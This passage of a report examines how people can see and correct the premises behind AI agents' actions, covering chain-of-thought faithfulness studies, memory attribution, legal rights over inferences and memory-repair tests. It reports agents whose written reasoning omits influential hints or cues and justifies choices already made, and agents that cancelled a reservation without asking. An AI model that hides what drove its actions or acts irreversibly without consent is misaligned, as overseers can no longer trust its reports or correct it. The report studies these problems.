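| Learn the truth, then choose | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.97 |

If the agent keeps the room, R is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, because given its own beliefs, it should have cancelled. I is 0.97 − 0.70 = 0.27, and the total regret is 0.42. Keller can eliminate I by telling the agent when she leaves, but this may not eliminate R, since an agent that acts against its own beliefs may also act against corrected ones.

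In the grid world, reasoning reduced R but increased I:

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise. R also fell from 0.316 to 0.199 in states the probes hadn't seen in training.

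The exact size of R is uncertain. The estimated values predicted only 29 per cent of the agent's moves in new states before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, so some of the gap may come from misjudging what the agent preferred. The probes identified the agent's exact square 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent after it, so some of the apparent loss of precision may come from the probes themselves.

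Okcu and colleagues tested when the agent settled on a choice by interrupting its reasoning at many points and forcing it to choose. In the median case, the forced choice stopped changing 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning. When the agent stated a decision in its reasoning, the forced choice had almost always settled before that point, typically about 500 tokens earlier (a token is a word or part of a word). A premise that first appears near the end of the reasoning may therefore be a justification for a choice the agent had already made.

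Changing the reasoning text strongly affected the model's choice. When the researchers replaced the start of the reasoning with text from a different decision, the model gave the move that matched the new text a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, against 0.13 to 0.17 for its original move. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice always changed its choice when its confidence was below 0.7, and did so in 62.5 per cent of cases when its confidence was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 per cent of cases overall.

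Editing activations had much less effect. Pushing them towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in at most 20.8 per cent of cases. But steering with assumption probes changed how flattering a chatbot's replies were, so the result depends on the task and the edit. For an agent like Keller's, a correction in words looks more promising than a slider connected to a probe.

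A grid world can't show how often ordinary agents act against their beliefs. This one had a single layout, four possible moves and no hidden facts. Keller's agent has to deal with missing emails, old notes and a user who may contradict them, and nobody can list every possible state of her trip and its value. There is some evidence of a similar gap in more realistic tasks. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, many earlier agents reported that two reservations existed and then cancelled one without asking.

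### Whether written reasoning mentions what mattered

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a product could show this text to the user. To test whether the text is faithful, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent, though both models are now old.

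In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is often all a user reads. The table combines both sets of results.

| Model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint | Words about the hint in the reasoning but not the answer |
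|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 88.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 23.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 19.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 36.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 32.6% |
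| All cases | 69.7% | 55.4% |

The three models that acknowledged hints most often in their reasoning usually left the hints out of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B used none of the relevant words in 819 answers. A short explanation in an agent's final message could therefore omit a premise that the agent discussed at length in its reasoning.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers test and count. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in 2025 and 74.8 per cent in Young's test, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports overall rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent from three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases. The comparison between reasoning and answers is even cruder, because it relies on searching for words such as "professor" or "consistent", which can appear for other reasons.

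How often models acknowledged an influential hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79 per cent of those presented as coming from a stolen answer key and 54 per cent of those based on a professor's opinion. The rate was lowest, at 36 per cent, for hints that the model had chosen the same answer in a previous conversation. These hints are the most like a stored memory, so reasoning text may be a particularly poor guide to whether an agent used its memory.

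Agents also find many of their premises in emails and files. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models from eight families, varying where and how they received information about the user. In one scenario, the model advises on a county vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and the user's political views could influence its answer. The researchers put the same text about these views in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. The text either summarised the views or consisted of raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model had to infer them.

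When answers followed the user's views, all 15 models were less likely to mention the tailoring in their reasoning if the views came from a tool rather than a message, or if the model had to infer them. The difference between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo-3.1-32B. These figures don't measure how often a model follows the user's views. OLMo rarely followed views that it got from a tool, so it had few chances to do so without mentioning it.

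Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a model both followed the views and failed to mention it. If 50 per cent of answers follow the user's views and the reasoning mentions this in 60 per cent of those, the rate of silent use is:

0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2

Silent use was more common with tools for every model, by 3 points for Gemma 4-E4B, 6 for GLM 5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, 17 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 21 for Qwen 3.5-27B. An answer can match someone's views by chance, so not every case shows influence, but the researchers counted only questions on which the model took no firm side without the cue.

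Telling models to name their sources didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because they became less open about information in the user's message. These results are discouraging for someone in Keller's position, because her agent's premise came from an email and an inference about her habits, the kinds of source that the models mentioned least.

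Mentioning a premise still doesn't prove that it had any effect. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested this by inserting a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning. To pass, the model had to react to the argument, and its reasoning and answer had to be consistent. It could follow the argument to the wrong answer or reject the argument after identifying the flaw, but it couldn't silently switch to a different conclusion.

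Across 12 open models, about half of the cases passed. Qwen3-32B had the highest pass rate, at 73.3 per cent, while gpt-oss-20b scored 32.1 per cent, gpt-oss-120b 27.5 per cent and Magistral-Small 26.1 per cent. Most failures were breaks in the argument, not cases in which the inserted text had no effect. gpt-oss-120b scored low even though it was among the best at acknowledging hints, so a model can be good at mentioning an influence and still write reasoning that doesn't lead to its answer.

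When an agent corrects a mistake without showing the correction, its answer may improve, but the display becomes less useful. If Keller's agent writes that she leaves on Wednesday but keeps the room until Friday, she will waste time correcting a mistake the agent didn't act on.

### Which memories made a difference

The same problem affects stored memory. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's list of sources omits some of the factors behind an answer. The list could also include a memory that the software retrieved but that didn't change the answer. To find out which memories matter, a provider has to compare answers with and without them.

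Ordinary usage records can't provide this comparison, because the software chooses which memories the model sees. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) reports that, in two standard tests, the software never retrieved 54 and 67 per cent of the memories containing evidence needed to answer a question. Deleting one of these memories wouldn't change the answer, so the memory would look useless even if the model couldn't answer correctly without it.

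Their solution is to choose some of the memories at random. The model in their main tests sees six memories at a time, and the software reserves some of the six places for random picks from a limited pool. In one example, two places over 90 questions give 180 random picks. Divided evenly among 32 memories, each appears five or six times. The estimated effect of a memory is then:

average score when the model sees it − average score when it doesn't

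Randomly removing memories from storage, the alternative tested, ranked a needed memory above an unneeded one 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Random retrieval did so 66 per cent of the time. On another test, estimating each memory's effect separately for each question gave 78 per cent. A memory that decides one answer may be irrelevant to the next, so users would learn little about a particular action from a permanent "important" label on a memory page.

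Behnam and Wang measured whether memories made answers more correct, but a provider could use the same method to test whether the sources an agent lists actually affected its action. For Keller's cancellation, the provider would randomly withhold the midweek note and count how often the agent still cancels. It should do this in a test copy of the task, because giving a real user's agent random memories could make its work worse.

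### Displays that pass and a rate to report

A display is most likely to pass the test if software derives the action from the facts displayed. Suppose Keller's agent has to enter her departure date in a field, and ordinary code uses that date to determine which nights to cancel. If she changes Wednesday to Friday, the code finds no nights to cancel. The agent can still enter the wrong date, but it can't cancel nights for a reason that isn't on her screen. The ledger of agreements that Chen and colleagues tested is similar, because software checks it before the agent acts. If a fixed formula scores Thomas Reed's application, the screening company can remove the eviction judgment and calculate exactly how much it changed the score.

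Other displays need testing for each product. Written reasoning shows which premises drive the action for some models and some kinds of premise, but the explanation in a final message is less reliable. A list of retrieved memories shows what the model could have used, which may differ from what it did use. A dashboard based on probes shows the premises that drive the action only if changing a value on it changes what the agent does.

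A provider could measure this and publish a faithfulness rate:

1. Draw a random sample of actions for which the agent displayed a premise.
2. Replay each task 30 times in a test environment, where no real hotel receives a cancellation.
3. Change the displayed premise everywhere it appears and replay the task another 30 times.
4. Count the premise as faithful if the action becomes at least 50 percentage points more or less common.

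Karvonen and colleagues used the same 50-point threshold for edits that changed a behaviour, and counted a change of 15 points or less as no effect. A provider should report the cases in between separately. If 720 of 1,000 displayed premises pass, the rate is 72 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost $1 to $2 each, although long agent tasks would cost more to replay. The provider is best placed to run these tests because, as Han and colleagues found, companies often prevent outsiders from editing a closed model's reasoning.

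The provider should also replay each task with the user's correction added, because in practice Keller will add a correction. If the agent would act on either of two premises, the replay would show that correcting one of them isn't enough.

An agent could score well on a single rate by displaying only the most obvious premise, such as the name of the hotel. The provider should therefore also search for premises that change the action and report how many of them the agent displayed. If investigators find 900 such premises and the agent had shown 540, users could see only 60 per cent of what they might need to correct. The provider should break down both rates by whether the premise came from the user's message, a tool, stored memory or an inference, since a good average could hide a poor result for inferences.

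## Whether inferences and scores can be corrected like facts

Suppose the screening company deletes the eviction judgment from Thomas Reed's file, and he applies for another flat. The new landlord's AI agent finds that he has had three addresses in four years, and predicts a 70 per cent chance that he will move out within a year. The landlord therefore demands a double deposit. Reed asks to see his file, but all three addresses are right, so he finds nothing to correct.

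Agents often act on inferences. A travel agent might book hostels because it has inferred that Ruth Keller likes cheap hotels, and a recruiter's agent might reject an applicant who seems likely to leave. More than half of the ChatGPT memory entries that Dash and colleagues studied contained psychological information, such as preferences and goals. But lawmakers designed correction procedures mainly for errors in records, such as a wrong date of birth or a repaid debt still listed as owed. People disagree about whether those procedures should also cover the conclusions a system draws from the records.

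### Four kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Example | What would show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | "Reed has had three addresses in four years" | A better record, such as his leases |
| Inference about the present | "Keller likes cheap hotels" | Her own word, or a record of what she chooses when she is free to choose |
| Prediction | "Reed has a 70 per cent chance of moving out within a year" | A relevant fact the system left out, or the outcomes of many people with the same score |
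| Evaluation | "Reed is an unreliable tenant" | A false fact behind it, or proof that the system measured something other than reliability |

People can often confirm or correct an inference about the present in one sentence. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes an AI system that looked at photos of someone standing next to a horse and inferred that the phone's user might own or ride one. The user explained that the person in the photos was their daughter.

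Predictions and evaluations are harder to verify than facts. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt contrast a woman's income range, which an organisation can check by asking her, with the prediction that she will apply for a mortgage within two years and the judgement that she is a "high-risk borrower".

Organisations can also mistake a prediction about someone's behaviour for a measure of their character without noticing. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe a hiring system that accurately predicts how long people stay in a job. An employer reads one applicant's short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence and rejects her. But how long people stay also depends on working conditions and on what other jobs they can get, so the system hasn't measured diligence.

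More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Reed may have moved three times because he is restless or because his landlords kept selling up, and his address history would look the same either way. In mathematical terms, let *p*(*o*) be the distribution of everything the landlord can observe, and let *q*(*z* | *o*) be an assumption about how an unseen trait *z* relates to it. Together they give:

*p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*)

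Summing this over all values of *z* gives *p*(*o*) for any *q*, so every assumption about the trait fits the observations equally well. The landlord needs another kind of evidence to choose between them.

A missing fact can also make an accurate forecast misleading. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts students' marks from test scores. With made-up numbers, suppose each test point adds 0.5 to a student's later marks and each step in school quality adds 2. Students with one more test point come, on average, from schools that are 0.1 steps better. A system given only the test scores will associate each point with 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 marks. If one student scores 20 points less than another, the system predicts 14 marks less, and 4 of those reflect the average difference in school quality between students with those scores. The forecasts may be right on average,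 but a university that treats them as a measure of students' capacity to learn penalises some students for their schools.

### Colorado's exclusion

Under the law that the Colorado General Assembly passed in 2026, people can ask after an adverse decision how to correct "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate personal data". The law doesn't require companies to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If Reed's file listed a flat where he had never lived, he could have it corrected, but he couldn't demand a change to the 70 per cent prediction.

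Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) explains that the law is more likely to cover software that scores or ranks job applicants than software that only organises their papers. So a company often doesn't have to correct the outputs that bring a system under the law.

The limits of the exclusion are also unclear. The law doesn't define "protected evaluations", and its list doesn't include inferences about the present. If an agent wrongly labels a tenant a smoker, she could argue that the label is inaccurate personal data, while the landlord might call it an opinion. Reed could still ask for a human review of the deposit, and the reviewer could cancel the deposit without changing the score.

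*From Defense to Advocacy* (2026) uses the term "accuracy trap" for the problem that people have a right to correct facts but not to challenge interpretations of them. For instance, a lender might refuse a customer a loan because a system inferred a health condition from her purchase records. If the records are accurate, she has nothing to correct, and she has no right to challenge the inference.

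### The Nowak ruling

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same exam four times. He challenged the last result and lost, then asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it held about him. It sent him 17 documents but not his exam script, and the Irish data protection authority declined to investigate. His case led to the 2017 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner*.

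The Court held that Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data, because the term includes opinions and assessments. This gave him a right of access to them, subject to some exceptions. But he couldn't use the right of rectification to replace wrong answers with correct ones. The Court reasoned that accuracy depends on why the data was collected. The institute had collected his answers to find out what he knew at the time, and his mistakes were part of that information.

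The Court did allow some corrections, such as when the institute has mixed up two candidates' scripts, lost some of the answers, or recorded a comment that doesn't match the examiner's evaluation. Mixing up scripts is much like the error that made Reed lose his first flat.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) concludes that people can correct the record of an assessment but not the assessment itself. On this reading, an exam candidate can have his mark changed if the examiner decided on 48 and typed 38, but he has to appeal against the result if she gave 38 to an answer that deserved 48.

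The Court's focus on purpose may help people more with an agent's inferences than it helped Nowak. To plan Keller's trips, an assistant stores the note that she goes home midweek. A false note fails at that purpose, so she has a good argument that it is inaccurate. A wrong exam answer still serves its purpose, because it shows what the candidate didn't know.

### Why the law protects evaluations

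One reason for the limit is that employers, landlords and examiners must be free to form their own opinions about people, and those opinions would be worth little if the people concerned could rewrite them. Even Wachter and Mittelstadt, who want wider rights, accept that organisations should keep their autonomy in evaluating people.

If people can dispute their scores, the disputes might never end. When forty people apply for a flat, the 39 who are turned down have a reason to dispute their scores, and no document can prove that any of them is "reliable". If the landlord raised the score of everyone who complained, the scores would measure how willing people are to complain.

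These are good reasons not to let people dictate their own scores, but much weaker reasons not to let them correct claims that somebody can check. If an agent wrongly infers that Reed smokes, correcting the mistake still leaves the landlord free to prefer non-smokers.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt describe inferences as "economy class" personal data under EU law, because people have weaker rights over them. For example, an organisation that buys a score from another company generally has to notify the person, but one that calculates the score itself doesn't.

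In 2019, they proposed a new right to reasonable inferences. It would cover inferences that invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, as well as predictions and opinions that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using such inferences on a large scale, an organisation would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this purpose;
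3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge the inference and supply more information. Reed could argue that past addresses are an unfair basis for setting a deposit, or that the forecasts are unreliable, without having to prove how long he will stay.

Germany had a similar rule for credit scoring from 2010, though it is no longer in force. The rule required scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and it banned predictions based solely on a person's address.

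The proposed right wouldn't force the landlord to change the prediction. Wachter and Mittelstadt expect organisations to correct a checkable claim once somebody disproves it, since both sides benefit from accurate data. Under their proposal, a person can only try to persuade the organisation to change a prediction, and a landlord with plenty of other applicants has little reason to listen. The duty to justify inferences in advance seems more valuable, because a regulator could use it to stop a bad method before it affected thousands of people.

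### Whether an opinion can be inaccurate

Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, argue that no new right is necessary to bring opinions under the accuracy rule, because the GDPR already requires all personal data to be accurate. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An opinion about a person combines facts with a framework for interpreting them.
2. The facts can be wrong, and the accuracy rule clearly applies to them.
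3. No framework gives certainty, but some are more reliable than others. A doctor's diagnosis is generally more reliable than a layperson's, and smell is no way to diagnose broken ribs.
4. The law requires only as much accuracy as the purpose demands. A few errors in a genome sequence don't matter if its only use is to identify someone.
5. An opinion is therefore inaccurate if its framework is too unreliable for the way an organisation uses it.

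Some legal scholars object that opinions don't describe an objective reality and so can't be inaccurate. This objection is weak for a diagnosis of broken ribs, since the ribs are either broken or not. It is stronger for a label like "unreliable tenant", because two landlords could agree on every fact and forecast about Reed and still disagree about how much reliability they can reasonably expect.

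Requiring accuracy could also conflict with free expression. In a Polish case about a councillor who had accused colleagues of money laundering, the European Court of Human Rights recognised that politicians need to be able to make unproven accusations in public debate. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius reply that the required accuracy depends on the context, so the law can demand less of a politician than of a credit bureau. By the same reasoning, "has a connection to a horse" may be accurate enough for a company that advertises riding boots, because the parent might buy a pair for the daughter, but not for an insurer that wants to charge the parent more.

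Regulators can use this argument to reject bad methods, but it helps individuals less, because a good method can still be wrong about one person. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that neither the GDPR nor India's data protection law sets out how someone could show that an inference is inaccurate. They add that a *calibrated* score isn't statistically inaccurate just because it is wrong for one person. With a calibrated score, for example, events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

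### A 70 per cent prediction about a tenant who stays

Suppose Reed pays the double deposit and is still in the flat three years later. If the prediction was calibrated, about 700 of every 1,000 applicants with his score moved out within a year and about 300 stayed. Reed would be one of the 300, so his staying doesn't prove the prediction wrong. Mukundan and colleagues stress that an unlikely outcome can follow a well-founded forecast.

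The outcomes of many tenants would be much better evidence. If each tenant's true chance of moving out is 70 per cent, half or fewer will move out in about 15 per cent of groups of 10, but in fewer than one in 10,000 groups of 100. Reed can't collect these figures, but the company that sells the score can, and a regulator could demand them.

Reed may also have had useful evidence on the day he applied. Say his employer had posted him to three different towns, and he has now been given a permanent job near the flat. The agent didn't know this. Out of the 1,000 applicants, 200 have a permanent job nearby:

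| Applicants | Number | Moved out within a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a permanent job nearby | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Without one | 800 | 660 | 82.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

The 70 per cent figure is right for the whole group, but 20 per cent is a better estimate for Reed. The agent calculated correctly from accurate records, but it lacked a fact about him. Reed can supply that fact before the landlord sets the deposit, whereas he would need a year to show that he stayed. The landlord only has to check Reed's employment contract and run the prediction again, without debating whether Reed is restless.

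This wouldn't help everyone. Of the 800 applicants without a permanent job nearby, 140 would still stay, and nobody could identify them in advance from this information.

### Partial remedies

When an input is false, the organisation can correct it and recalculate the score. The landlord can keep using the same formula, so this avoids most of the objections to letting people correct evaluations.

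When the inputs are true but incomplete, the person can add a statement. The GDPR lets people complete their data this way. Wachter and Mittelstadt report that an EU advisory body applied this to a profile predicting heart disease, so the patient could add information to it. A fixed scoring formula would ignore Reed's explanation of why he moved, but an agent built on a language model can read it and take it into account.

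People can supply the missing fact more easily if they see how confident the system is and why. Reed can see what he needs to explain from "70 per cent likely to move out within a year, based on three addresses in four years", but not from "unsuitable". The basis should also stay attached to the claim when others use it. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe how Swiss police labelled a woman a prostitute in their records because of business cards she was carrying. The inference was wrong, but without a note of its basis, another agency would have taken it for a fact.

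Lawmakers can also ban certain uses of an inference. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Mukundan and colleagues propose a more general procedure, the "Validity Case", in which an organisation states the claim it relies on, the evidence for it and the uses the evidence supports. If the evidence falls short, the organisation has to gather more, narrow the use, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it affected. A landlord might then be allowed to use the 70 per cent forecast to plan when to advertise the flat, but not to set Reed's deposit.

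They also argue that when the evidence supports only a range of values, an action should be justified for every value in that range. Reed's chance of moving out is 20 per cent if he has a permanent job nearby and 82.5 per cent if he doesn't. If the landlord charges a double deposit only when the chance is above 50 per cent, the agent should ask Reed about his job before deciding which deposit to charge.

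## Whether a correction reaches everything built on the error

By the time a screening company deletes the eviction judgment from Thomas Reed's file, its software may have labelled him "high risk" because of it, and two landlords may have saved copies of the report. One of them has already refused him a flat. Deleting the judgment doesn't remove the label, change the copies or get him the flat.

Ruth Keller tells her agent that she flies home on Friday, and it corrects the date. But because of the wrong date, it has already declined her Thursday meeting, told a colleague that she would be home, and noted that she usually leaves midweek.

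People disagree about how far a correction should go. Some consider it finished once the entry is right, because later decisions will use the corrected entry. Others expect the organisation to find and redo whatever it derived from the error. The second approach prevents more harm, but it takes more work and requires a record of which claims were derived from which.

### Beliefs stored with their reasons

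Jon Doyle's "A Truth Maintenance System" (1979) describes a program that keeps such records. It stores each belief with its *justifications*, the other beliefs it follows from. A belief is "in" while at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. When a premise goes out, the program rechecks everything that depends on it.

A landlord's agent might hold five beliefs about Reed:

| No. | Belief | Justification |
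|---|---|---|
| 1 | The eviction judgment is about this Reed | The name and county match |
| 2 | He has had three addresses in four years | His application form |
| 3 | He is likely to fall behind with the rent | Belief 1 |
| 4 | He is likely to move out within a year | Belief 1 or, separately, belief 2 |
| 5 | The landlord should refuse him | Beliefs 3 and 4 together |

When Reed proves that the judgment isn't his, belief 1 goes out. Belief 3 had no other support, so it goes out too. Belief 4 survives because his address history supports it without the judgment. Belief 5 needs both 3 and 4, so the agent no longer has a reason to refuse him. The agent would still refuse him if it had deleted only belief 1. Deleting everything connected with the judgment would have removed belief 4, which is still justified.

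Johan de Kleer's version (1986) labels each belief with the smallest sets of premises that are enough to support it. The label of belief 3 is {1}, and belief 4 has two sets, {1} and {2}. Belief 5 gets {1}, because premise 1 leads to both 3 and 4. The set {1, 2} would also support belief 5, but the program drops it because {1} alone is enough. Before anyone decides whether Reed is right, the program can show what his complaint would change by crossing out every set that contains 1.

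Doyle also let a belief depend on the absence of another. Keller's agent could believe that she leaves on Wednesday because it has a Wednesday confirmation and no newer one. When a Friday confirmation arrives, the agent stops holding that belief, even though it still has the Wednesday email.

Doyle also ruled out circular support. Keller's agent might infer the midweek note from her Lisbon flight, use the note to guess that her Oslo trip ends on a Wednesday, and then count Oslo as more evidence for the note. After she corrects the Lisbon date, the note and the guess would still support each other. Doyle's system marks both as out because neither has support from outside the circle.

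The method has two limits for agents. A second justification helps only if it is independent of the first. If a tenant database copied the judgment from the court's website, an agent that counts the two as separate sources will keep refusing Reed after it drops one of them. A larger problem is that a language model doesn't produce justifications in this form, and the reason it gives for a conclusion may not be the one it used.

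### What ChatGPT's controls leave in place

As described earlier, hiding a detail in ChatGPT doesn't delete its source, and deleting a chat doesn't delete any saved memory made from it. OpenAI says other controls also leave some information in place.

| What the user does | Effect | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalise answers | Mentions in past chats; a log for up to 30 days |
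| Disconnects an app such as Gmail | ChatGPT loses access to the app | Past chats that used its content |
| Turns memory off | ChatGPT stops using memory, apart from limited safety uses | All past chats |

An error can therefore come back. If a user turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats she kept, including one about a flight she later changed. Slow or incomplete deletion may also bring errors back. In tests by Jarin and colleagues, ChatGPT repeated some planted facts after the researchers had deleted both the chats and the memories.

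When a user corrects a detail instead of deleting it, OpenAI's instructions don't mention any further check for conclusions ChatGPT drew from the old version. If Keller corrects her flight date, she should check for herself whether the midweek note is gone.

### Memory that keeps old versions

Agent memory systems handle updates in very different ways. In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) compare their own system with ten others. Mem0 overwrites or deletes the old value and loses the record of where it came from. Memobase also deletes the user's original messages after processing them, so nobody can check a doubtful fact against what the user wrote. HippoRAG leaves contradictory facts side by side, while Zep keeps the old fact and marks it as no longer valid. Zhu and Wu are describing competitors, but the differences are easy to check. They matter for corrections because a system that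 has discarded the source of a fact can't work out what else came from that source.

Their own system adds new events to a timeline without removing old ones, and stores each item's origin, date and a pointer to the evidence. It answered 95.60 per cent of questions correctly on LongMemEval and 93.60 per cent on LoCoMo, two tests of memory for long conversations. These scores are excellent for recall, but they are weak evidence about whether a correction reaches the conclusions drawn from a changed fact, because such tests score only the final answer.

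*Reglos* (2026) describes another design that never rewrites a fact. Each fact has one date for when it holds, another for when the system learned it, and a label that separates the user's own beliefs from objective facts and from things the assistant said. When the user changes her mind, the system closes the old fact and adds a new one. Every night it rewrites her profile from the facts that are still current, so a correction should reach the profile without her editing it. Until that rewrite, however, an agent that uses the profile may still be working from the old version.

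Old versions also allow *rollback*, restoring the memory to an earlier state. If an agent misread a batch of emails on Monday, its developer could go back to Sunday's copy. But that would also discard the correct facts the agent learned on Monday, and could bring back details the user has deleted since Sunday. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes this conflict between restoring a memory and respecting a later request to erase it.

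The survey also describes an experiment in which agents learned skills over several rounds, with each round building on earlier skills, some of them harmful. When the experimenters removed only the original harmful skills, the agents recovered little of their lost performance. When they also removed everything built on those skills, the agents recovered more, but not all of it. Skills aren't facts, but Doyle's account would predict this result.

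To save time, some systems store the numbers a model computed while reading a user's profile and reuse them later. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which reusing such numbers sometimes led to different decisions than recomputing them from the same visible text. A user who corrects the text of her profile would therefore also need the provider to recompute the numbers.

### Noticing a change and repairing what depends on it

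A memory system can fail in two ways after a correction. It may not detect that a stored conclusion is out of date, or it may detect this but derive the wrong replacement. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes the two. Each invented person in the test has a year of emails, messages, calendar entries and other records, from which a language model derives 48 items. Six of these depend on the person's own definitions. For example, an "important contact" might be anyone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period.

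The researchers then changed a record, deleted one or altered a definition, and checked each affected item. They describe the share of items that end up correct with a formula:

(1 − *m*) × *r* + *m* × *a*

Here *m* is the share of changes the memory misses, *r* is the share of its repairs that are right, and *a* is the share of unnoticed items that are correct anyway.

After a definition changed, one version of the memory detected nothing and had 7.5 per cent of the affected items right. Another detected nearly every change and had its model derive the items again, but only 6.7 per cent were right. Detecting the changes didn't help because the model got most of the new values wrong. None of the four open-weight models tested, which have up to about 20 billion parameters, got more than 25 per cent of the changed values based on definitions right. Ordinary code that applied the same definitions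 to the records got at least 91 per cent right.

Putting some of these figures into the formula shows how much repair matters. A memory that misses no changes but has *r* at 0.25 gets 25 per cent of the items right, while one that misses one change in five but has *r* at 0.91 and *a* at 0.075 gets about 74 per cent right (0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.075).

This weakness is partly specific to small models. When a Claude model could see every record relevant to a definition, it came close to exact recomputation. The small models also did much better when they wrote a short program for each definition and the memory ran the program on its records. For an agent like Keller's, this suggests storing "usual day of return" as a calculation over her trips, which the software can rerun whenever she corrects one.

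It is hard to decide what to recheck. One version of the memory rechecked an item when the records that its model had cited for that item changed. It caught every change of definition but missed records that became relevant later, such as a new meeting that turns someone into an important contact. Another version rechecked an item whenever anything in its sources changed. It flagged more than 99 per cent of the items that were still correct, and so in effect rebuilt the whole memory each time. MemoRepair, a system that Xu and colleagues summarise, comes closest to Doyle's approach. It withdraws everything derived from a source that is no longer valid, then recomputes, regenerates or removes each item. But it depends on the memory having a complete record of where everything came from.

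Without such a record, systems lose track of the more distant consequences. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) tested whether memory systems could identify the facts that a change makes invalid. It used F1, a score out of 100 that falls both when a system misses invalid facts and when it flags valid ones. Mem0 scored 65.1 for facts one step away from the change, 47.2 for facts two steps away and 30.8 for those further off. Seven other methods, including one that gave the model its full history, showed the same decline, though the test had only 40 cases of this kind. In Reed's case, such a system would be more likely to drop "likely to fall behind with the rent" than the refusal based on it.

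### Models that have the new fact and use the old one

Even with an accurate memory, an agent may act on the old fact. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built a test of whether agents know that a memory is no longer valid. As *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) explains, it uses three kinds of question, which for Keller might be:

- Does she still go home midweek?
- Which airline is best for her usual Wednesday flight home? (The agent should reject the premise.)
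- Can you plan her trip to Oslo? (The agent should allow for a Friday return without a reminder.)

An agent could pass the first and fail the third. A plan can also depend on a fact without mentioning it, so searching the agent's plans for "Wednesday" would miss some that need redoing.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, give an idea of how often systems fail to use what they have. They tested 13 set-ups, from models that read the full history to dedicated memory systems, on 835 facts about 20 users. They asked about the same fact at different times and in different ways. In one part of the study, they took 300 questions and checked whether a simple search tool could find the conversation that contained the answer:

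| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The search didn't find the conversation | 21 | 7.0% |
| The search found it, but the original answer was wrong | 220 | 73.3% |
| The original answer was right | 59 | 19.7% |

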